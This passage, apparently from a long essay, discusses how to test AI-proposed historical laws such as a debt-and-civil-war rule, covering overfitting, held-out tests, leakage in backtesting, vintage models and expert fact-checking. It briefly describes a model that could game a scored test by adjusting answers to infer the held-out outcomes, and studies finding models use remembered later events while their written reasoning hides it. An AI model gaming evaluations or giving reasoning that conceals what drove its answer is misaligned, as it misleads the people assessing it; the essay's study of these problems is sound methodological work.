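*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which would explain both examples. In the urn example, there is only one number to estimate from 1,000 draws, so there is little room to overfit. Someone who builds a rule around 20 states has a great deal of room, so success on new states is evidence that they didn't overfit.

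This seems the right way to think about the debt rule. A model that answers from memory leaves no record of how many rules it tried, so we need to test its rule on new cases to find out whether it is overfitted.

Prediction also has a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated if the theory came after them, since nobody could have adjusted them to suit it. A historian who classifies new states after hearing of the debt rule could skew the classifications to fit it, even without meaning to.

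### A test on ten unseen states

Suppose we choose five heavily indebted states and five lightly indebted ones. The debt rule predicts civil war within 30 years for the first five, and we add the prediction that the other five will stay at peace. We count nine or more correct predictions as a pass.

If the rule is worthless and each prediction has an even chance of being right, it passes in 11 of 1,024 cases, or 1.1% of the time. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, the rule passes 74% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 69 for a pass and about 0.27 for a fail. The table shows how each result would change the probability that the rule is 90% accurate, if the only alternative is that it is worthless.

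| Before the test | After one pass | After two independent passes | After one pass and one fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 82% | 2% |
| 1% | 41% | 98% | 16% |
| 5% | 78% | 99.6% | 49% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A prior of 50% might suit a published finding. Dolan (2026) reports in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Those findings were mostly narrower than a law about large states, and researchers had already tested them on data. A rule that a model produces on request should have a much lower prior. If the prior is 1%, a rule that passes one test is still more likely to be worthless than true.

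The test includes lightly indebted states so that the rule can't pass merely because war is common. If all ten states were heavily indebted and 80% of large states had civil wars regardless of debt, a worthless rule would pass 38% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the rule is true from 1% to only about 2%. With five heavily indebted states and five lightly indebted ones, a worthless rule would pass at most 1.1% of the time, however common war is.

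The rule might also be partly right. A rule that is 70% accurate passes 15% of the time. Suppose we start with a 1% chance that the debt rule is 90% accurate, a 10% chance that it is 70% accurate, and an 89% chance that it is worthless. After one pass, the chances become 23%, 47% and 30%. We should then expect the rule to do worse on the next ten states than on these.

### How repeated testing uses up the cases

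If a model tries 100 unrelated, worthless rules on the same ten states, about one will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 66%. Suppose instead that the 100 rules are versions of the debt rule with different thresholds and time limits, with a 1% chance that one of them is correct. Each version then has a prior probability of 0.01%, which a pass raises to only about 0.7%.

The problem is worse if the model gets its score after each attempt. It could submit ten predictions, then change them one state at a time and check whether the score rises or falls. Ten scores would be enough to work out what happened in every state, so the eleventh attempt would be perfect. A researcher who adjusts a rule after each disappointing score gains information about the answers in a similar way, but less efficiently.

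Cynthia Dwork and colleagues presented a partial remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their program, Thresholdout, controls access to the held-out cases. When an analyst asks how often a rule is right, the program compares the rule's accuracy on the original cases with its accuracy on the held-out ones. If the two are close, it returns the original accuracy, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out accuracy plus random noise and counts that answer against a fixed limit. It stops answering when the limit is reached.

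The noise hides how much any single case contributed. This works well for surveys with thousands of respondents, but fewer cases require more noise for the same protection. With ten states and a budget of one, moderate protection would require noise averaging about 20 percentage points, or two states out of ten. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad rules this method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out cases. It proposes revealing only whether a rule passes, instead of its score. This makes the held-out answers much harder to work out, but 100 worthless rules would still produce about one false pass. Because historical cases are so scarce, the simplest approach is to open the test set once, for one rule.

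### Where to find unseen cases

Future events are the safest choice, since nobody can have used them to form a rule, but leaving out a region is faster. A model could search for rules in European states and then test the one it chooses on Southeast Asian states. Leaving out whole regions is better than leaving out scattered states, because a war that spread from France to its neighbour could otherwise help both to form the rule and to confirm it. But the model has probably read about the wars in Southeast Asia, and that knowledge could influence its choice of rule even if the search uses only European data. A vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen past date, could avoid this problem for events after that date.

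Newly opened archives are also useful because they can reveal unseen facts about known events. We may know that a state had a civil war but not how much it owed. If historians find the account books, we can test whether heavy debts were more common in states that went on to have wars. The surviving books may not be a fair sample, though. A treasury that burned down in a civil war leaves no accounts, so the test could miss the states that matter most.

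### Predicting experiments before anyone publishes them

Experiments produce new facts about people much faster than history does. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. They had GPT-4 simulate how a range of Americans would respond to each version of the material, and took the difference between the simulated responses as its predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, which was at least as good as human forecasters did, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies.

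A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but it can still have got their sizes wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the real shifts. GPT-4 made this kind of error in the study, the final version of which *Nature* published in 2026. The economist Steve Bickley notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining the model's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

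The latest follow-up, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), covers economic interventions. Vivalt gave six models researchers' preregistered study plans and compared the models' forecasts with results released after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, which had the latest cutoff, forecast 862 results from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small relative to how much people differ. Small errors are easy to achieve if most effects are small, so Vivalt also tested two simple baselines. The average squared error was 0.021 for Astra, 0.040 for always predicting no effect, and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

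The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time. To limit leakage, Vivalt excluded studies whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports. The models recalled some results from the excluded studies but none from the ones she kept. They still beat the rivals when she dropped the papers they had forecast best, which are the ones most likely to have leaked. However, she could match only some of the registered questions to published results, and studies with detailed plans may be easier to forecast.

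This is strong evidence that models know something general about how people respond to interventions. It is better evidence than earlier work provides. For example, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but those experiments were already public, so a model could have remembered some of the answers. Accuracy was also lower on experiments about ethnicity and social norms, which matter to many claims about how societies divide.

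Realistic answers are not enough to show that a model can predict effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to people's real answers as the predictions of simple regressions fitted to real data. But the models' errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. Showing the models examples of real answers from similar people made their simulated answers more realistic but usually made their predictions of the effects less accurate. For one model, the error on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 percentage points.

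The models also made simulated people too consistent. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11. In one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned through a theory linking values to behaviour. A model with this tendency could easily produce a neat law of society that doesn't hold for real people.

Nobody can assign debts to states at random, so an experiment can't test the debt rule itself. It could test the proposed mechanism, for example by telling some wealthy taxpayers that a tax rise will go to the state's creditors and others that it will pay for roads. If a model forecast the results of many such experiments better when it used the theory than when it didn't, that would support the theory, whereas a good overall forecasting record would not.

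### Simulated societies

To get histories with known laws, a programmer could create 200 imaginary worlds, each with its own states, debts and wars. In half of them debt would make civil war more likely, and in the other half it would have no effect. A model would receive the records without being told which kind of world they came from.

Suppose the model reported a debt law in 80 of the 100 worlds that had one and 20 of the 100 that didn't. Each report would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 5% prior to about 17%. Some of the planted laws should be surprising, such as a law that light debt leads to war, so that the model can't succeed by repeating what it has read. The worlds should also have missing records and wars that spread between neighbours. Even then, the test would include only the difficulties the programmer thought of, so the ratio for real history would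 probably be lower.

Researchers also simulate societies by having language models play the people. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they have studied polarization, universal basic income and hurricanes this way. The survey recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and try out experiments, not as substitutes for research on people. This advice is especially good for grand claims. If a model has learned from history books that indebted states collapse, the ministers and rebels it plays may act accordingly, and the simulation will then seem to confirm the rule without adding any evidence.

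The evidence on simulated people is mixed. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated small groups making foreign-policy decisions. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, and the original experiments were published in 2022, so the model's training data may have included them. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, a fault that would make a simulated society look more divided than the real one.

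Running a simulation many times doesn't fix such faults. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) compared 268 versions of a game about contributing to a common fund, and notes that agreement among them measures stability, not accuracy. *SocioVerse2* (2026) has a better procedure, in which each experiment's design specifies the real data the simulation must match and the reference conditions for scoring it. Census patterns and official statistics can then show that the simulation is wrong.

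### A protocol for the debt rule

Anyone testing the debt rule should first define what counts as a large state, as debt service and as a civil war, and decide how to handle awkward cases such as the Fronde. They also need a policy on missing records, since that choice decided the first result on moralizing gods. One historian can then work out the debts while another classifies the wars, with neither seeing the other's results. This removes most of the danger that Dellsén describes.

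They should then register the rule, the ten states, each prediction and the pass mark in a public archive that records the date. *State of the field*, a review of why prediction matters, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. The philosopher Michael Gardner compared this to fabricating results. A dated entry makes the pretence harder, though it can't show whether the outcomes were already in a model's training data.

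The registration should also name a simple rival rule. For the debt rule, the rival could predict another civil war in any state that has had one in the past 30 years. If both rules get nine states right, knowing a state's debt has not improved the predictions. If the rules disagree about only four states, only those four can show which is better, and the debt rule would get all four right by luck one time in 16. Ten states may therefore be too few to show that the debt rule is better than its rival, even if they are enough to show that it is better than a coin flip.

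Finally, the testers should log every rule they try, including those they abandon, and set the pass mark accordingly. If the log has 100 unrelated rules, requiring ten correct predictions out of ten would cut the chance of any false pass from 66% to 9%. But a rule that is 90% accurate would then pass only 35% of the time. With 20 states and a pass mark of 17, the chance of any false pass would be 12% and the 90% accurate rule would pass 87% of the time, so finding ten more states is worth considerable effort.

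### Claims that change what they describe

A public forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If lenders believed the debt rule, they might refuse to lend to any state near the one-third line. The state might then stop paying its soldiers, which could lead to a civil war that the debt alone would not have caused. Belief in the rule could also make its forecast wrong, if finance ministers responded with concessions that kept the peace.

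Past cases largely avoid this problem, because seventeenth-century treasurers could not have read the rule and changed policy in response. For future cases, researchers could register a sealed forecast and publish it afterwards, but then finance ministers could not act on the warning. If researchers publish it at once, they should specify which reforms would count as a response. Otherwise a defender of the rule could explain any lasting peace by saying that someone must have heeded the warning.

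A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a state's risk of civil war is 90% if nobody publishes a forecast, and falls by half a percentage point for every point in the published figure. Publishing 90% would cut the risk to 45%, but publishing 60% would cut it to 60%, making the forecast correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a figure that remains correct after publication exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the outcome. To find that figure, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which may be harder than predicting the war.

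### True theories that predict badly

A true theory can also fail a held-out test because the system is chaotic. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 follows an exact law. If its value is x one year, it is 4x(1 − x) the next. Biologists have used equations like this to model animal populations. A small error in measuring x roughly doubles each year on average, so an error of one billionth makes forecasts useless after about 30 years. On a test that required forecasting 30 years ahead, someone who knew the law would do no better than someone who had only studied how often each value occurs.

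We could still test the law in other ways. It predicts next year's value almost exactly, and implies that over a long period x will be below 0.25 a third of the time. A theory of history might similarly predict the next few years, or how often civil wars occur in a century, without predicting when any particular war will start.

Predictive success doesn't guarantee understanding either. Del Giudice (2024) warns against using predictive models to explain things, since their designers often make them unrealistic on purpose to avoid overfitting. The debt rule could pass both tests on unseen states because heavy debt accompanies some other cause of war, such as a long foreign campaign, in which case paying off the debt might not prevent the war.

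Before the test, a theory's defenders should say how far ahead the theory can predict. Otherwise, they could blame every failure on chaos. The debt rule already sets a limit of 30 years, so its defenders can't use that excuse.

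## Testing claims on the past without leaking the outcome

We can test the debt rule on the past instead of waiting for future cases, because we already know what happened to every state that crossed the debt line before 1996. Forecasters call this backtesting. Someone could describe the world of 1900 to a model, ask which states would have a civil war by 1930, and score the answers the same day.

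Modern models are trained on text that describes how past events turned out, which can cause leakage, where knowledge of an outcome reaches a model that is supposed to predict it. If the training text described a state's civil war, a correct forecast of that war is no evidence that the model has learned how debt contributes to such wars.

### Questions, searches and cutoffs

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that outcomes had leaked into earlier backtests in several ways, including through the choice of questions. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. Similarly, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions with known answers can work out that Queen Elizabeth did not live to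 be 100, since she would have reached that age in 2026.

One test set included only questions whose answers were known by January 2024. A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could qualify only if the war had already begun, so the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had answers that could be deduced this way, as did at least 10% in another set.

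Questions written from news reports can also give away the outcome. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before it happened. The researchers estimated that over 90% of the dataset containing this question was similarly overspecific, though they call this judgement subjective. They also trained a small 2021 language model on earlier questions from the dataset and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

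Searches can also leak the outcome. A forecasting model often has a search engine that should return only pages from before the test date, but the dates on web pages are unreliable. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak, because search engines rank them using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

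Knowledge cutoffs are unreliable too. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, because its training data can't include anything later. The researchers showed that these leaks make published scores hard to trust, but not how much any of them had raised the scores.

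### Telling a model to forget

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that telling a model to ignore everything after the test date only partly prevents leakage. They tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, telling them to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. They then compared scores on events that all the models could have read about with scores on events that came after every model's cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the scores should have been about equal. It closed only 48% of the gap, and only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to the debt rule.

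The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that came after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23, so greater ability can't explain DeepSeek's earlier lead.

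Reading a model's reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Almost 99% of the reasoning models' explanations did not refer to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built around knowledge cutoffs, cites research that also found such instructions unreliable.

### Measuring the leak

If we can't switch off a model's memory, we may be able to measure how much it contributes. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, do this by splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and finding the earliest date at which the public could have known each one. They then weight each claim by its Shapley value, the average change in the forecast's score when that claim is added, over every order in which the claims could be added:

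leakage rate = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim was unknowable at the test date and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast for France, made as if in 1780, uses claims about the crown's interest payments (φ = 0.3), the nobles' tax exemptions (φ = 0.1) and the meeting of the Estates General in 1789 (φ = 0.4). Only the meeting was unknowable in 1780, so the leakage rate is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

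Zhang and colleagues used this measure on three models. When the models were only told to respect the test date, the rate was between 1.0% and 5.2%. Adding a date-limited search raised it to between 4.7% and 13.1%. On questions about events after the models' cutoffs, whose outcomes the models could not have remembered, the rate with search was still 17% to 19%.

Their remedy, TimeSPEC, checks the date of each claim, searches again to replace any that fail, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. This cut the leakage rate to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and the forecasts were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than with unchecked search. Performance fell much more when one model had to rank companies by how their shares would do between December 2019 and June 2020, a period dominated by an unforeseen pandemic. Its score dropped from 0.724 to 0.613, on a scale where random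 rankings average 0.5. Its performance barely changed on US Supreme Court decisions, which depend largely on earlier law. Predicting the unexpected collapse of a state is probably more like predicting share performance during the pandemic.

However, TimeSPEC can check only what a model writes down. Li and colleagues found that forecasts benefit from memory even when the written reasoning shows no sign of leakage, and the model that makes TimeSPEC's final forecast still has its memory. A high leakage rate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low rate doesn't rule one out.

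### Correcting the score

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use forecasts instead of explanations to measure leakage. The usual check is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on later ones. To show that this check is unreliable, they tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. A model legitimately knows more about the months just before and after its cutoff than about later ones, and this looks like leakage under the usual check.

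A better check compares the model with a second one that has not seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in a similar way. Suppose the first model has a Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while the second model's score goes from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same events. The first model's score worsens by 0.05 more than the second's. That difference is the estimated effect of leakage, so the first model's corrected score on the earlier events is 0.15. Without a suitable second model, we can look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually.

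To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. When 64 documents stated an outcome, the Brier score of the copy that saw them improved by 0.063 relative to the other copy. There was almost no difference when no documents stated the outcome. The methods also found a jump at the right date in the copy with the leak.

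Even a partial leak can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a model without leakage would give a state a 30% chance of civil war, and the war happens. Its Brier score is 0.7², or 0.49. If a faint memory of the war moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to 0.35², or about 0.12, so three-quarters of the error is gone. In general, a leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes w(2 − w) of the squared error. Surprising outcomes leave the most error to remove, so leakage will exaggerate a model's accuracy most on the collapses that nobody expected.

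On forecasting questions, the researchers found one clear sign of leakage in a released model, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They found nothing significant at the other models' cutoffs, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. On dated programming problems, where earlier work had documented leakage, they found significant jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each model's own cutoff and at none of the other dates they tried.

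These tests cannot rule out leakage when a model forecasts the wars of the seventeenth century. Those wars predate every current model's training cutoff, so there is no jump in accuracy at the cutoff to look for. The comparison model would need to be trained on nothing about the wars and still be nearly as capable as the model being tested. Capability matters because a weaker comparison model can make leakage look larger, as happened when Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

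### Models trained only on old text

Vintage models avoid some of these problems because their developers try to keep later text out of training. The ChronoGPT series has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) say the training text came from dated web snapshots, news archives and scientific literature. To teach the models to follow instructions, they had GPT-4.1 screen example conversations and kept only those it rated with full confidence as using no knowledge from after 1999.

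TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), has a much earlier cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details, since these could carry later information. When they trained the model to answer questions, each answer could use only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

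Talkie, the largest of the three, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They used a program to remove documents containing phrases that were out of place before 1931. But they also used modern Claude models to judge and polish talkie's conversation, and acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour; an earlier version started answering in listicles.

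### Whether the filters worked

ChronoGPT seems to have passed its leakage tests. In one test, He and colleagues gave each version three successive American presidents and had it name the next. The versions were right in 67 of 83 cases before their cutoffs and in none after. In another test, on major events such as the 2008 financial crisis, they were right in 76 of 80 cases before the cutoff and in none of 76 after it.

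A wrong answer about an event after a model's cutoff doesn't prove that nothing leaked into its training text. Every version with a cutoff from 2015 onwards answered "George W." for the 2008 election, although its training text must have mentioned President Obama many times. A version that got this wrong could also get a later president wrong, even if the name had leaked.

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They first measured how improbable each event's description was under the model. Improbability rose for events around 1913, but stayed roughly flat for a modern model. They then asked the model about 1,744 of the events. The better of two versions gave the right year and correct details for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it.

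The 0.1% rate, one correct answer out of 1,168, is less reassuring than it looks because TypewriterLM also recalled only 6.2% of the events it was meant to know. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, having read about 16 of them would produce one correct answer on average. The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library had catalogued every volume under the year its series began, so later volumes got through the filter.

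On the same test, talkie gave no fully correct answers about events after 1930. Yet Levine and colleagues report that it has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Asking direct questions about likely leaks therefore revealed some that a broad test had missed.

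### What vintage models can foresee

So far, vintage models have shown little foresight about major events. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. The forecast was wrong but reasonable, since some informed people in 1930 would have agreed with it. Details of that war had also leaked into talkie's training text, which is another reason not to treat a wrong forecast as proof of clean data.

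Levine and colleagues also measured the improbability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Improbability rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that events became harder to anticipate further past 1930, but some of the rise may come from unfamiliar words, since talkie would assign a low probability to a description of a television broadcast even if the event itself was predictable.

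ChronoGPT did better at a much easier task, judging whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price the next day. He and colleagues calculated the Sharpe ratio of the resulting trades, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary. It was 0.95 for ChronoGPT and 1.76 for the best modern model they tried, which was twice as large and trained on far more text. They concluded that at least 54% of the modern model's apparent skill would survive without leakage. Predicting share prices a day ahead is useful to a trader, but it is very different from predicting what will happen to states over 30 years.

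We can infer little from these failures about what a frontier model could do with the same evidence. On a test of common sense, TypewriterLM scored 36% and talkie 50%, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, scored 49%. ChronoGPT is about as small as GPT-2 XL. Modern wording accounts for some of TypewriterLM's difficulty, since its score rose to 40% on a set of questions rewritten in older prose.

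Old text is also scarce and badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text may be available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English, so their training data contains little of what most past states wrote about their own finances.

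If talkie studied the debts of states before 1930 and found no pattern, we would learn almost nothing, because it would probably find none even if one existed. A correct and surprising forecast would be much better evidence, if the researchers could rule out a leak.

### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to use a capable model but disguise the case. Finance researchers have replaced company names in news reports so that a model can't recall how the shares did. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes an earlier study by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin in which removing the names improved trading results, even in the period covered by the model's training. Distraction by the names had apparently hurt the results more than recall had helped them. Historical names could also distract a model, which might forecast peace for Switzerland because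 of its reputation, regardless of the country's debt.

A date alone can leak the outcome, even when names are removed. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more or less than 2% a year in that quarter. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would give 0.5. Versions of ChronoGPT whose training data could not have included the outcomes scored 0.48, and six of seven modern models did significantly better.

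They also found that a model can score above 0.5 without having memorized any outcomes. A version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on later quarters, apparently because its general associations with dates happened to match the period. Similarly, the words "seventeenth century" in a test of the debt rule could lead a model to predict war even if its training data never mentioned the state in question. A model's score should therefore be compared with that of a model that has no memory of the outcomes, rather than with 0.5.

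A model may recognise a historical case even after its name and date have been removed. Suppose a deeply indebted king summons a national assembly that has not met for 175 years. Many readers would recognise France in 1789, and a model trained on thousands of books about it is even more likely to. The exact size of a debt could identify a less famous state. We could remove more details, or round the figures, until the model can no longer name the state, but this may also remove evidence that a good forecast needs. Even then, Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model could still use knowledge it doesn't mention.

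A useful check is to change only the debt figure. A model applying the debt rule should change its forecast, while one that has recognised France may still predict a revolution.

### Backtesting the debt rule

Once we fix the debt rule's terms, anyone can apply it by comparing a state's debt service with a third of its revenue, so a model's memory can't affect the prediction as it can when the model makes the forecast itself. Leakage can still affect which states we test, which figures we use and how the model came up with the rule.

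The choice of states could easily go wrong in the same way as the question about Sudan. Suppose debt is irrelevant, and six of the 20 large states that crossed the debt line in 2010 will have a civil war by 2040. If the wars are evenly spread, about three will have happened by 2026. These are the only settled cases, because the other states still have 14 years left. A test limited to settled cases would therefore score the rule three out of three. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which we could already have confirmed any of the possible answers. For the debt rule, this means testing only states that crossed the line before 1996.

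The debt figures should come from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. Historians have good reason to examine the finances of a state that collapsed, so they may have found loans there that they would have missed in a peaceful one. A model searching modern histories would then find more debt where a war followed, much as the search for Wuhan turned up the virology institute. Treasury accounts from the time would be safer, if they survive for both kinds of state.

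The hardest leak to remove comes from the rule's origin, because the model had probably read about every famous civil war before it proposed the rule. Ideally, a model with a 1913 cutoff would propose a rule, and we would test that rule on states that crossed the line between 1914 and 1995, but TypewriterLM is probably too weak to propose a good one. A frontier model could instead look for rules in disguised records from before 1914, but we would have to check whether it recognised the states. TimeSPEC's approach could catch a rule if the model cited later events to justify it, but not if those events influenced the choice without being cited.

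The people who design a test also know how history turned out, and this can influence their choices. Luo and colleagues ended their training text in the year before the First World War, a cutoff that seems natural only to someone who knows what came next. Many empires collapsed in the decades after 1913, so almost any theory of collapse would do well on a test that began there. Levine and colleagues instead chose the end of 1930, because American copyright had expired on works up to that date. Researchers could go further and pick the starting date at random. But they would still have to decide to measure debt and predict civil war, and they will have learned to suspect debt from the same histories as the model.

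## What human experts can and cannot check

Historians can also judge the debt rule by reading its sources, following its argument and deciding whether they believe it. How much their approval should count depends on whether they checked a single fact (such as how much a treasury owed in a given year), the inference from 20 states to large states in general, or the whole theory, with its account of creditors, taxes and a divided elite.

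### Checking single facts

Suppose the debt rule comes with a report that cites several hundred sources, and the model has misread 5% of them. A historian who checks one source at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 30 random checks all find nothing is 0.95^30, or 21%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one misreading, the historian needs about 59 checks.

This optimistically assumes that the historian recognises every misreading. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level training check research reports that AI agents had written. Each specialist had published in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the sentences they checked were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error, such as an invented reference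 or a reversal of cause and effect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Four in five test sentences were faulty, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the faulty ones, even if they got every sound one wrong.

If the historian overlooks 40% of the misreadings they check, they have a 40% chance of finding none in 30 checks and need 99 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours to verify. Even at one hour each, 99 checks would take about two and a half working weeks.

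The specialists did much better when they had a disagreement to settle. In later rounds, an AI agent that disputed a label had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the test sentences rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same sentences again, but the result suggests that experts are better at judging a specific objection than at finding an error unprompted.

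Random checks also give every source equal weight. A misread debt figure for a state near the one-third line could turn a hit into a miss, while a wrong date for a battle would probably change nothing. So the historian should check the debt and the outcome for all 20 states, which is only 40 facts, and sample the rest.

Checking a sample of a theory's own sources cannot reveal what the theory leaves out. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four omitted Indigenous practices, which environmental scholars have documented extensively, and a newer model did the same nine months later. For the debt rule, a similar omission would be a heavily indebted state that stayed at peace. The audit could find every source in the report accurate and still miss that state. To catch omissions, the historian should draw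 states at random from a list someone else compiled and check whether the report accounts for each one.

Waddington also asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. The first answer had the wrong author, Julius Streicher, who published the book; Ernst Hiemer wrote it. The same answer included a correct reference to an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. An answer in a later session included the false claim that Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and a resource recommended as scholarly in a third session was a neo-Nazi edition. Waddington could tell the good lead from the errors because she knew the material, and she concludes that such failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool".

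That is a little too pessimistic. Someone who knew nothing about the book could have asked about the diary in several sessions, noticed that the answers conflicted, and looked it up. But repeating the question about forests would not have helped, because all the models left out the same thing. We also can't infer from her examples how often models fail. She reports that the same tools led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known existed.

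### Checking the inference

A historian may know what the French crown owed in 1788 and still be unable to say whether 18 out of 20 is an impressive score. That depends on how often lightly indebted states had civil wars, how closely the 20 states were connected, and how many rules the model tried. Specialists can help with the connections, such as by pointing out that two of the wars were really one war that crossed a border. But knowledge of the period won't help them work out how many rules the model discarded. The reviewers who approved most of the opposing immigration analyses had the same difficulty. A model's own account of its reasoning may also be wrong. To judge the inference, an expert needs a complete record of the search or a set of new cases.

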